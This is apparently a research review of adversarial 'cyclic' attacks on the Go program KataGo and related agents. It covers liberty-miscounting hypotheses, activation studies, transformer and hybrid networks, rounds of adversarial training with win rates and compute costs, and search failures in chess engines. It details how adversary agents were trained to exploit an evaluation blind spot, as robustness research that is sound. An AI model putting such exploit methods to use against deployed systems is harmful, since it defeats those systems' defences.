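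Wu, writing as lightvector on another forum in *Ars Technica article about go*, says the network may add up eyes in the same way. That would be an even worse mistake, because a ring with one eye would seem to have two and so be permanently safe. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape, and it appears constantly in training.

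Wang and colleagues note that KataGo's developers supply liberty counts to the network as hand-coded inputs, because Go programs sometimes overlooked the capture of very large groups. These inputs mark only stones with one, two or three liberties, so if Wu is right, the miscount must involve either eyes or groups with more than three liberties. The inputs may also help the network detect the danger at the very end, when the ring is nearly out of liberties.

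### Two definitions that ordinary games rarely separate

Wu contrasts two ways to define a group's liberty count. The correct definition is the number of distinct empty points next to the group. The other is a recursive sum that starts at one stone, adds the empty points beside it, and does the same for each neighbouring stone of the same colour without turning back. It includes a correction for empty points that the group touches from several sides.

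The set is the more elegant definition, but the recursive sum is easier to compute because it needs no record of the stones already visited. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a graph without keeping such a record. The code works on trees but never finishes if the graph contains a loop. A neural network has a fixed number of layers, so it would eventually stop counting, but its total would be too high.

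In 2023, Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation, that a convolutional network learns an easy but wrong method because the method rarely fails on the data, though he allowed that the details might be wrong. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says people are "not entirely sure why" networks make this mistake.

The interview describes another rule of thumb that fails on rings. An eye is false if the opponent can threaten some of the stones around it and force the owner to fill it in. Players usually check the four points diagonal to the eye, and if the opponent holds at least two of them, the eye is probably false. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, which human players also misjudge at first, a ring has two eyes that both look false by this test. But the stones on either side of each eye are also connected the long way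 round the ring, so the opponent cannot cut them apart and the group lives.

The false-eye rule would make a network underrate a ring, whereas double counting would make it overrate one. The adversary wins by capturing rings that KataGo rates as safe, so the false-eye rule can't explain those wins by itself.

### What changes when the ring is broken

One participant in the online discussion doubted that miscounted liberties fully explained the failures, since KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu answered that this supports his view, because the failures appear only when there is a large loop. The edits he made, described earlier, broke the ring without letting the enemy stones inside escape, and the misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the stones inside.

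Wang and colleagues made their edits as small as possible. In a position they built by hand, swapping the colours of two adjacent stones closes or opens the ring. The swap doesn't change the score, the liberty counts, the safety of any group or the best next moves, yet many KataGo networks evaluate the two boards completely differently. In a position from one of Pelrine's games, changing the colour of a single stone had the same effect on the evaluations and changed the score by at most one point.

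These edits are good evidence that the loop causes the error, because an accurate evaluator would barely change its estimate after them. They don't show that the network is counting liberties, since a method for judging eyes or connections that works only on tree-shaped groups would fail on the same boards.

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo also misjudged a ring with one stone missing. This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the count moves only between touching stones. Such a count would reach the two ends of the broken ring and give the right answer. The hypothesis can still hold if the network treats stones as connected whenever the opponent can't separate them, as human players do, since the count could then cross the gap.

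KataGo also has trouble with large groups that are not rings, at least without search, since most of the groups that the adversary captured midway through its training had other shapes. Rings may be the worst case of a more general difficulty in judging large groups.

### Activations inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They ran networks without search on three pairs of positions, each differing only in whether the ring was closed, and compared the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. The ring was doomed in the hand-built pair and the pair from Pelrine's game, and safe in a third pair adapted from one of the adversary's games.

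They then compared nine KataGo networks from successive stages of training on the position from Pelrine's game. The activations of the last two, which had trained on ring positions, were close to those of the 2022 network up to about layer 11 and then diverged from them, most clearly around layers 21 and 22. The other networks, which had received only more ordinary training, stayed much closer to the 2022 network throughout.

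Layer 26 has 256 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the whole board. Two or three of them, especially M4 and K15, differed across the entire board between the 2022 network and the newest one. The same channels stood out when the researchers kept the 2022 network and opened the ring. With the safe ring, the difference was visible but fainter. As a check, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the loop was already broken, and M4 and K15 no longer stood out.

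The study found channels whose activity depends on whether the ring is closed and changes after training on rings. Wang and colleagues caution that these channels may not be the original cause of the error, since the networks start to diverge several layers earlier.

A simpler reading is that the channels carry the network's overall estimate of who is ahead. That estimate changes when someone opens a doomed ring and when training corrects the network. It should change less when the ring is safe anyway, and not at all when the edit is irrelevant. The researchers also found that the sign of the activations depends on whose turn it is, which fits an estimate made from the viewpoint of the player to move. If this reading is right, M4 and K15 reflect the result of the mistake and provide little evidence of how the network arrived at it.

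Researchers would learn more from an intervention in which they copied the values of M4 and K15 from the broken-ring position into the closed-ring position and checked whether the forecast improved. No published study seems to have done this. In the 2023 discussion with Wu, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network said that one group had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress.

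### Testing a transformer

All the programs known to be vulnerable in 2023 probably used convolutional networks, so convolution was an obvious possible cause. KataGo's network is not purely convolutional, because one of Wu's first improvements let some layers gather information from the whole board at once. He explains to Go Magic that a local decision can depend on a ko fight in the opposite corner. But a summary of the whole board doesn't show which stones are connected, so the network may still have to trace a group step by step.

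In each layer of a transformer, the design behind large language models, every point of the board can instead draw information directly from every other point. Before anyone had tried this, Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would handle rings better.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go agent that uses a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images. The network has 16 layers and trained only on games against itself, for the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor. With 65,536 visits per move, the agent won two of three games against professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, it lost the other after misplaying a complicated opening pattern called the flying dagger. KataGo had overcome a weakness in the same pattern by training on hand-made positions, which the transformer never saw.

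Without further training, the original cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The new version fills most of the board and tends to build small groups inside the ring. In one sample game, the adversary had its inner group in place by move 49, and the transformer closed the ring around it at move 248. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack at 65,536 visits.

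Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve it. The experiment shows that a network can have the weakness without convolution, but not that convolution makes no difference. A transformer also has to work out which stones form a group within a fixed number of layers and with no built-in record of the stones it has already counted, so it could learn the same faulty sum. The transformer agent was also trained with less than a twenty-fifth of the computation used for the 2022 KataGo network, which may explain some of its mistakes.

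### Hybrid networks

Ju and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and the other with three blocks replaced by transformer blocks. They tested both on 24 games in which the adversary had built rings against KataGo.

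The first test measured how well each network predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The convolutional network had a mean squared error of 2.58 and the hybrid 1.07. Predicting the wrong owner with full certainty for every stone would give an error of 4, while predicting 0, which favours neither player, would give an error of 1. The hybrid was therefore much more accurate than the convolutional network, but on average no better than predicting 0 for every stone.

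In the second test, each network played on against the adversary from positions where the ring was already on the board, 30 times from each of the 24 openings. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of these games and the hybrid lost 23.9%. Ju and colleagues give margins of error of about three percentage points, calculated as if all 720 games were independent. Because there were only 24 different openings, the real uncertainty is larger, but probably not large enough to explain the gap.

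| Agent | Training games | Opponent and setting | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (mainly convolutional) | Self-play | Original adversary, 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| Transformer of Tseng and colleagues | Self-play | Original adversary, 512 visits | 2.5% |
| Transformer of Tseng and colleagues | Self-play | Retrained adversary, 65,536 visits | 78% |
| Convolutional network of Ju and colleagues | Human games | Original adversary, ring already on the board | 70.4% |
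| Hybrid network of Ju and colleagues | Human games | Original adversary, ring already on the board | 23.9% |

The last two rows are directly comparable, and they suggest that architecture matters. But nobody retrained the adversary against the hybrid. The transformer looked very safe until someone retrained the adversary against it, so the hybrid's 23.9% is weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker that had adapted to it.

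Ju and colleagues also tested ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the outcome may depend on a stone in the far corner. They froze each trained network and trained a small output layer, called a probe, to predict from the network's activations whether the group would escape. The probe was right 59% of the time on the convolutional network and 80% on the hybrid, so the hybrid seems to carry more long-distance information.

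The same technique could test the liberty-counting hypothesis. Researchers could train a probe on tree-shaped groups to predict a group's liberty count from KataGo's activations, then apply it to rings. If Wu is right, the probe's count should be too high for a closed ring and about right once the ring is cut. That result would be much stronger evidence for his mechanism than anything published so far.

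KataGo has since started to use transformers. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (May 2026) announced experimental support for training them, and by August the project had released transformer networks for general use. *Transformers are here*, from the analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but doesn't mention cyclic groups. There seems to be no published cyclic attack on these networks, so it's unclear whether they share the weakness.

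### Why the training games do not correct the error

Wu estimates that large rings whose stones are not safe for some other reason arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and usually makes the Go news. The 2022 network had trained on about 57 million games, so by this estimate fewer than 57,000 of them contained such a ring.

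Even those games rarely show that the count is wrong. As lightvector points out, a ring that looks safe under the faulty method is often safe anyway. Self-play can hide the remaining cases, because neither copy of the network attacks a weakness that both overlook.

Suppose that one game in 10,000 exposes the error, and that the network gave the wrong player a 99% chance of winning. Its cross-entropy loss in that game is about 4.6. Learning the correct method would then lower the average loss over all games by less than 0.0005, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a 50/50 forecast. Almost any small improvement in ordinary positions would lower the average loss more, and the correct method would probably also use more of the network's capacity.

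A lack of examples seems to be enough to produce this error, even without self-play. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games also misjudged rings badly, and human experts seldom build them. Self-play may well make the error worse. Tseng and colleagues suspect it in particular, because an agent that only ever plays a copy of itself may explore too little and settle into a flawed way of judging groups.

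The effect of adding examples supports this explanation. KataGo's developers set a small share of its self-play games, at most a few tenths of a percent, to start from positions with rings. Within two months, Wu saw dramatic changes in the network's predictions for many such positions. He concludes that rings must previously have appeared in a far smaller share of games. The change also shows that a convolutional network can judge many rings correctly if it is trained on enough of them.

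### How architecture and data combine

In the 2023 discussion, one of the attack's researchers asked whether the fault lay with convolutional networks or with AlphaZero-style training, and another participant suggested it could be both. Wu's account explains how. The architecture makes the faulty definition slightly easier to learn than the correct one, and because almost no training examples distinguish the two, that small difference is enough to determine which one the network learns.

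On this account, changing either factor should help, but changing only one may not be enough. The experiments fit this account. Ju and colleagues changed the architecture but kept the data, and the errors shrank. KataGo's developers changed the data and mostly kept the architecture, and many of the errors disappeared. Tseng and colleagues replaced the architecture but trained on self-play without added rings, and the weakness remained.

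The participant who suggested both causes gave an example. Suppose a network cannot recognize rings in general but can learn to treat them as dangerous in the top left corner. When an adversary that has been winning there moves to the top right, the network learns that rings are dangerous in that corner but forgets what it learned about the first. This cycle then continues around the board forever. The network can't solve the problem by avoiding surrounding its opponent's stones, because it would then lose ordinary games.

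The example is unlikely if taken literally, because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere on the board, so what the network learns in one corner should largely carry over to the others. The chase is more plausible across different kinds of fight. Wu tells Go Magic that rings can differ in their number of liberties, how many of those they share with the enemy, the size of their eyes, and whether a ko or a third group is involved. These features combine into an enormous number of cases. He says a person can often grasp the idea behind all of them from a few examples, whereas a network seems to need examples of most of the combinations.

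## Whether training on the failures removes them

Adversarial training adds examples of a failure to the training data so that the network learns to avoid it. KataGo's developers have included examples of rings in its training since December 2022, and Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of the 2022 network on them much more heavily. Both networks learned to beat the adversaries they had trained against, but then lost to new ones that built slightly different rings.

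### Self-play that starts from a ring

KataGo's method, which Tseng and colleagues call positional adversarial training, changes only where some self-play games begin. At first, about 0.08% of games started from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's play. The developers later added other rings that Go players online had found KataGo misjudged, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. Two copies of the current network play on from each starting position as usual, and the result trains the value head.

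Starting games from positions that contain a ring helps only if one of the copies captures the ring when it is doomed. The search can find the capture when it is close, and training on the result then corrects the network's estimate for that position. A search that begins a few moves earlier can use the corrected estimate, so the correction should gradually spread back to positions where the ring can still escape.

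Training with rings worked very well against the original adversary. Without search, the 2022 network had lost every game to it. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that after five months of this training, the May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%), also without search. Tseng and colleagues report that a later KataGo network never loses to this adversary. The network therefore no longer needs a deep search to handle these particular rings.

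Wu had already seen that this kind of training can work well on a single position. In a March 2026 Go Magic interview, he describes a famous whole-board problem from the early 1700s, in which one side has more than a dozen stones in atari that the opponent would be wrong to capture yet. He says a network with ordinary training was "basically hopeless" at it. Wu trained a network on games that all started from that position, and about halfway through the first week it began to find moves he had not seen in any human analysis. The problem stayed the same throughout training, though, but an attacker can change the position once the network has learned it.

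### Adversaries retrained against KataGo

Researchers retrained their adversaries against three of KataGo's defended networks. The adversaries used 600 visits per move, as before. The first adversary started from the original one, and the other two started from the first. The last column gives the extra training each one needed, in days on one V100 graphics processor.

| KataGo network | Training with rings | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 victim visits | With more victim search | Extra training |
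|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 1,155 days |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 days |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 293 days |

All three adversaries still win by capturing a ring. Against the May 2023 network, the ring moved from a corner to the middle of one side. The December 2023 adversary gives its inner group a distinctive shape, and the May 2024 adversary builds a larger, more elongated ring. KataGo's developer added positions from the December adversary's games to the training data in February 2024, but the May 2024 network was still vulnerable to the larger ring.

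The network with the most ring training also took the least computation to attack. Some of the reduction may come from the training schedule, which took larger steps than the one used for the December network. The later attacks also needed less additional training because they started from the May 2023 adversary, which could already build rings. Including all the earlier training, the May 2024 attack took 3,671 days of computation, about 9% of the amount used to train the network it beat.

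The defence also used little compute. KataGo used about 8,000 V100 days of training between the December and May networks, nearly all of it on ordinary games. If 0.3% of that went on games that started from rings, the defence took only about 24 V100 days. The rising win rates therefore show that a very small defensive effort did not keep up with the attack, and a larger one might have done better.

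*Positional adversarial training* includes sample games in which the victims used 65,536 visits. In one, the December 2023 network could have saved its ring as late as move 210, but lost it at move 217. In another, the May 2024 network made the losing move when it closed its own ring at move 198, and the adversary captured the ring at move 233. Some of those 35 moves were futile attempts to capture the surrounding stones. The adversary had also connected its stones so that the groups around the ring had plenty of liberties, which probably pushed the capture further beyond the reach of the victim's search.

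Pelrine learned both of the newer ring attacks and used them against the December 2023 network. With the first, he failed more than 20 times before he won at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he won at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

The end of the 512-visit game suggests that the training had partly worked. Pelrine threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring. Connecting the tail would have lost everything, and KataGo seems to have detected this, because it gave up the tail and played elsewhere. It was still well ahead and could have saved the ring on its next turn by capturing part of the inner group, but it again played elsewhere. Pelrine had failed repeatedly until he made the decisive threat look like an ordinary, valuable capture.

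### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then tried nine rounds of iterated adversarial training, which alternates between improving the defender and improving the adversary. They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original ring adversary. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results against that adversary stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the new defender until it won most games at a chosen number of victim visits or reached its compute limit.

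In this method the adversary captures the ring itself, so the training result doesn't depend on a copy of KataGo finding the capture, as KataGo's method does. It also needs no Go expert to write positions. But each game starts from an empty board and the ring has to form during play, so the defender gets fewer useful positions for the same computation.

The defender quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games with 256 visits per move, though it rarely reached 100%. With as few as 16 visits, it could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. It apparently did not forget old attacks while learning new ones, probably because its training data still included games from every earlier round. This is evidence against a worry from the 2023 discussion that a network might forget the danger in one corner as soon as the attack moved to another.

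The adversary still kept finding new versions of the attack. All of them targeted a ring, but the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it varied. Human players find these differences subtle, and the differences don't make the attack harder to stop. In all the ring attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate from the defended KataGo networks and the transformer, the victim could have captured the adversary's inner group first.

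In the ninth round, Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary for longer than in any earlier round. They also trained two new adversaries against the final defender. Neither had played the defender's intermediate versions. The atari adversary started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet attack rings, and the stalling adversary started from the finished original. The training totals in the table include any training inherited from an earlier version.

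| Adversary against the final defender | Total training | Win rate | With more victim search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary from the nine rounds | 7,337 days | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 |
| Atari adversary | 1,401 days | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |
| Stalling adversary | 2,434 days | 91% at 512 visits | fails at high visits |

The defence also made the network weaker in ordinary play. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues had expected some loss when they chose such a large share of adversarial games. The loss comes from using a limited network and limited training for both rings and ordinary games, since a perfect player would handle both.

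### Why search stops one attack and barely slows another

At 4,096 visits, the same defended network lost 59% of its games to one adversary and 4% to another, probably because the two adversaries differ in how far ahead they require the network to look.

The atari adversary builds a long ring and leaves many stones in atari. In Tseng and colleagues' example, the victim mistakenly fills in its own last liberty when almost any other move would do. The capture is then close enough for a search of a few thousand visits to find, even if the policy head gives the capturing move a low prior, though a search of 512 visits often misses it. Nobody has published comparable trap lengths for the adversary from the nine rounds, but its slow decline suggests that the network misjudges its rings well before the capture is within reach of the search.

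Search affects these attacks differently. The figures below extend the earlier rough comparison to them and give the victim's gain in Elo points for each tenfold increase in its visits.

| Opponent | Range of victim visits | Victim's gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Atari adversary against the final defender | 512 to 4,096 | 890 Elo |
| Ordinary play, older KataGo network | 1,600 to 80,000 | 490 Elo |
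| Ring adversary against the December 2023 network | 4,096 to 65,536 | 230 Elo |
| Ring adversary against the May 2024 network | 4,096 to 65,536 | 125 Elo |
| Nine-round adversary against the final defender | 4,096 to 65,536 | 100 Elo |

Extra search helps more against the atari adversary than it does in ordinary play. Against the last two adversaries in the table, it helps about as little as it helped the undefended 2022 network, which gained roughly 135 points per tenfold increase in search against the original attack. Training and search can therefore work well together, but only where the errors that remain after training occur close to the capture. If the network still misjudges a whole kind of ring from an early stage, it needs nearly as much search as if it had never seen a ring in training.

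The atari adversary's 4% is also weak evidence that the network is safe at 4,096 visits, because the adversary's training stopped making progress, as can happen when small changes to a strategy no longer improve it. The same thing seems to have happened to the adversaries in the fifth, sixth and eighth of the nine rounds. They did poorly against the defenders they were attacking, which made those defenders look robust. But the final adversary beat all of the defenders, even at high visit counts, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had stopped improving.

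Still, the successful adversary had taken more than five times as much training as the atari adversary, and it had practised against every intermediate defender. An attacker who can download only the final network could not do that, so the defence may have considerably increased the computation such an attacker needs to win at 4,096 visits, though by how much is unknown. Experiments can only show how much computation is enough to beat a network, because an attack that fails might have succeeded with the same computation and a better method.

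### Too little generalisation or too few examples

These results may mean that the network learns each kind of ring almost separately. Tseng and colleagues take this view of their own defenders, whose learning did not seem to carry over smoothly from one variation to the next. If so, an attacker only has to find a kind of ring that the training missed, and there may always be one.

Wu attributes the existence of so many kinds of ring to about ten features that can vary. Besides the differences described earlier, a ring may be solid or loosely connected, the group inside it may be alive, dead or unsettled, and there may be a second ring inside the first. Ten features with two possibilities each would give 1,024 combinations, and with three each they would give 59,049. KataGo's volunteers generated about 408,000 training games in one week of late 2026, according to KataGo's training statistics.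 If 0.3% of those games still started from rings, that would be about 1,200 games a week, or roughly one for each of the 1,024 combinations. Covering all 59,049 once would take most of a year.

Ordinary capturing races have just as many variations, but self-play explores them in millions of games. The network doesn't generalise well enough from those races to rings. Once an adversary finds one weakness that wins, its training rewards it for exploiting that weakness rather than searching for others. The kind of ring it settles on is therefore partly arbitrary, and is little evidence of how many other kinds would have worked.

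The results can also be read more hopefully for the defence. A defender can learn to stop a fixed attack with little computation, and the attacks on defended networks take more training or win less often than the original did. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. In their contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, so the defenders were limited by the supply of new attacks. A faster way to produce varied attackers would let a defender train against far more of them.

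The nine rounds count against the simplest version of that hope, which is that adding more games of the same sort would be enough. The defender played 18% of its games against an adversary and still lost 59% of games at 4,096 visits. If KataGo gives 0.3% of its games to rings, the defender's share was about 60 times as large. But the defender's adversary games varied little, because they came from only nine adversaries, each of which repeated much the same attack. Nobody has tried hundreds of different attackers, so the second reading remains possible.

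Wu trained a special KataGo network for 9×9 Go on a diverse set of positions, including large trees of positions that the main networks had misjudged. He told Go Magic that this made the network much better, but that many lines still had questionable evaluations after months of training. Nobody was training an opponent to look for the remaining mistakes on this board. The network also lost the ability to judge other board sizes, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page.

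Researchers could separate the two readings by training copies of a network on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of ring, with the same number of games for each copy, and then training a fresh adversary against each one. If the adversary needed much more computation to beat the copies that had seen more kinds, greater variety would be helping. If it needed about the same amount, the network would be learning rings one kind at a time.

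Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods that don't depend on a collection of known attacks. One is to train a population of players with different strategies, which may discover rings without being shown them. Another is to let the defender keep learning during an attack. This would remove the attacker's main advantage so far, that the defender's weights never change.

### KataGo's defences in 2026

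There seems to be no published attack on a KataGo network released after May 2024. The network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was the strongest of its size, but KataGo had uploaded the first of a series of larger networks on 2 May 2024, and its developers expected that series to be by far the strongest at equal visits. The 56% win rate at 65,536 visits is therefore the latest available figure, but it was not measured on the strongest network of its time or on any current one.

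KataGo's main training run has since moved to transformers. The developers added the first ones on 25 August 2026 and prepared to switch self-play to them. By November the run's strongest rated network was a transformer. In September the developers wrote that training problems were probably still holding these networks back, so their ordinary strength will likely improve further.

Training on known mistakes also continued throughout 2025, so the developers warn on the *Extra Networks* page that a network some users privately fine-tuned in late 2024 might lack later corrections for blind spots. But KataGo's release notes from April 2025 to May 2026 list no change made specifically for rings. The closest is the experimental evaluation cache described earlier.

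In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still called the problem unsolved, because the network will misjudge some combinations of features and nobody knows how to make it reliable on all of them. He gave no figures, and he was speaking before the switch to transformers. His assessment fits the earlier experiments, in which training on known rings worked but the network still misjudged new ones.

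Rated games hardly ever contain rings, so KataGo's ratings cannot show whether the newest networks handle them better. The hybrid network of Ju and colleagues resisted the original ring attack better than a similar convolutional network and was also stronger in ordinary play, so it avoided the loss of strength that came with the nine-round defence. This is somewhat encouraging, though the network never played a retrained adversary.

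Testing whether an adversary can beat KataGo's current transformers would take fairly little compute. Tseng and colleagues needed only about 410 V100 GPU-days to adapt the original adversary to their own transformer agent. KataGo's transformers are much stronger and may have trained on many rings, so an attack on them could well take more.

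## Whether the fault lies in the value estimate or in the moves the search neglects

Training on ring positions changes both the value head and the policy head, so KataGo's improvement doesn't show which was at fault. If the value head misjudges the leaves of the tree, the agent needs a deeper search or a better value head. If the policy head gives the key move a tiny prior, the agent needs a wider search that tries more moves at each turn.

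With a fixed number of visits, a search can look deeper only by considering fewer moves at each turn. A million visits can cover every six-move sequence if the search considers ten moves at each turn, but only every four-move sequence if it considers thirty. A change based on the wrong diagnosis may therefore make the search worse.

The record of a lost game rarely shows which fault is responsible, because both leave the right move with few visits. The two faults also make each other worse, since the priors matter most when the value head gives the moves the same value.

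### Key moves that the search hardly tried

Crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, provides a clear case of a search neglecting a crucial move. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes a position in which White is far ahead in material but Black threatens immediate checkmate. White has 73 legal moves, and the defence depends on placing a knight on one particular square. The policy head gave that move a prior of about one in 37,000, ranking it 53rd, and the standard search never tried it in more than 10,000 simulations.

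A better estimate of the position after the knight move would have made no difference, because the search never evaluated that position. The program scores an untried move as a certain loss, so it tries the knight move only when the alternatives score almost as low. The search found the move fastest when the developers raised the priors of all moves that give check. This widens the search only along forcing lines, so it reduces depth only slightly.

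Plaskett's puzzle, a famous chess endgame study, is harder to diagnose. White can force checkmate, but it takes 29 half-moves (one player's turn each) and a bishop sacrifice when White is already behind in material. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave a corrected version of the puzzle to Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish 14. Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate. About 92% of them came after a knight capture that doesn't win, and only 0.36%, about 216,000, came after the knight check that starts the solution.

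The priors explain little of this imbalance. The policy head gave the capture 15.75% and the check 7.40%, a ratio of about two to one, but the visits split by more than 250 to one. The search also rated the capture lower, putting White's chance of winning at 3% after the capture and 5% after the check. Leela has another output that predicts how much longer the game will last. Maharaj and colleagues think that once every move looked lost, this output steered the search towards the capture because it predicted the longest game after that move.

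When the researchers played the first move, a check, for Leela, it found the mate after about 5.5 million positions. If the original search had divided its visits according to the priors, the check would have received about 4.4 million, nearly enough. But the value estimates were also wrong, since the search gave White a 5% chance after a move that wins by force. Accurate estimates would have drawn far more visits to that move.

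Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, report a similar failure in a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12. White can force mate in five moves, starting with a quiet rook move, but Leela did not find the mate after searching more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis blame the policy head, which gave a rook check a higher prior. Yet the winning move had the second-highest prior, 16.5%, so the search almost certainly examined it. If low priors kept Leela from finding the mate, they were probably the priors of later moves. If the value estimates were equal for all moves, the first move would get about 165,000 of a million visits, and the search would reach the mate only if White's other four moves had priors of about 5% or more.

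Both chess results come from 2021 Leela networks. No published work seems to have retested either position with a current network, so the results are weak evidence about today's engine.

In two other positions that Zhou and Riis describe, the policy head made a bigger mistake but the value head was right, and the search recovered almost at once. One of them is a pawn endgame built to imitate Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps. Haque and colleagues found the reverse in an endgame with very few pieces. The policy head rated two king moves about equally, but the value head scored the drawing move higher (0.91) than the winning one (0.85).

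| Position | Prior of the right move | Prior of the preferred wrong move | Higher value after | Positions searched to find the right move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in two | 16% | 61% | Right move | 15 |
| Pawn endgame imitating Nim | 21% | 50% | Right move | About 3 |
| Endgame of Haque and colleagues | 28% | 32% | Wrong move | About 12,000 |
| Mate in five | 16.5% | 36% | Wrong move, narrowly | More than a million |

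In these four positions, the value head's preference predicts how much search the correction takes much better than the priors do. But the researchers picked the positions as interesting examples, and none has a prior nearly as low as the one in crazyhouse.

### Why alpha-beta search is less exposed to a bad prior

Zhou and Riis say that alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly, though they report no test of this. Stockfish and most other conventional chess engines use alpha-beta, which gives the same answer as a minimax search of the same depth but skips moves that cannot affect that answer.

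Suppose White has already found a move that leaves the position level. The search then examines a second move and finds that Black can win a rook in reply. The second move must therefore be worse than the first, and the search drops it without examining Black's other replies. To do this throughout the tree, the program keeps two bounds, called alpha and beta. Alpha is the result the player to move can already guarantee, and beta is the most the opponent can already limit that player to.

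Alpha-beta examines far fewer positions than minimax if the program tries good moves first. A mate in five takes nine half-moves. With 35 legal moves at every turn, minimax would examine about 79 trillion final positions, while alpha-beta with perfect move ordering would examine about 54 million. On tournament hardware in 2021, Stockfish examined around 150 million positions a second, so it could plausibly find the mate almost instantly.

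Move ordering in alpha-beta does a similar job to the prior in MCTS, but a bad ordering only makes a pure alpha-beta search slower. The search still examines every move that it has not proved irrelevant. Because alpha-beta doesn't average, a forced mate changes its verdict on the first move as soon as the search proves the mate. By contrast, a textbook version of MCTS in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) still misses a short tactic after 2,000 iterations. The tactic starts with a knight capture that looks very bad until the search finds the right continuation, and such narrow tactics are common in chess.

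Stockfish takes shortcuts that bring back part of the problem. One of them, late move reductions, searches moves near the end of the ordering less deeply. In Plaskett's puzzle, Stockfish found the 29-half-move mate only at a nominal depth of about 40, after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions, probably because it ordered the bishop sacrifice near the end. Leela searched far fewer positions, but each of its evaluations takes much longer. Relative to the two engines' tournament speeds, Leela had about 34 times as much computing power and still failed to solve the puzzle.

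When the first move was given, however, Leela searched about 5.5 million positions to find the mate, while Stockfish searched about 500 million. Leela's search is therefore very efficient when its guidance is correct.

In ordinary endgames, the choice of search matters less. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29 on endgames with known results. Both engines made far fewer mistakes when they searched 400 positions, and the gap between them narrowed, although Leela still made fewer in the four sets of endgames tested with search. The 400-position limit favours Leela, because Stockfish can examine that many in well under a thousandth of a second.

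Alpha-beta would be much harder to apply to rings in Go. With 200 legal moves at each turn, finding a capture eight moves away would take about 3.2 billion evaluations, even with perfect move ordering. KataGo would need at least 13 days to do this on the consumer hardware described earlier. Like minimax, alpha-beta also tends to amplify errors in the estimates.

### A chess network that drops the right move

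Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, provide newer evidence on how the two heads disagree. They studied a Leela transformer whose 15 layers feed both heads. To find which move the network ranked highest after a given layer, they removed the contribution of every later layer and passed the result to the policy head. This is a version of the logit lens, which other researchers had developed for language models.

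Sandmann and colleagues applied it to chess puzzles with one clearly best line. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

Earlier research found that this network represents later moves in a combination and uses them to choose the first. Sandmann and colleagues cut the one connection that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. They tested this on 2,068 puzzles where the network showed signs of looking ahead and still ranked the right move first just before the last layer. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the researchers cut the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the network. So in at least some of the puzzles, the intermediate layer did not favour the right move just by luck, because the network had computed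 part of the solution before dropping it.

About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. A preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games, therefore seems to override the solution.

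In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy head prefers. Both heads misjudge the puzzle position itself, where the value head gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6%. That estimate rises to 75.6% after the right move.

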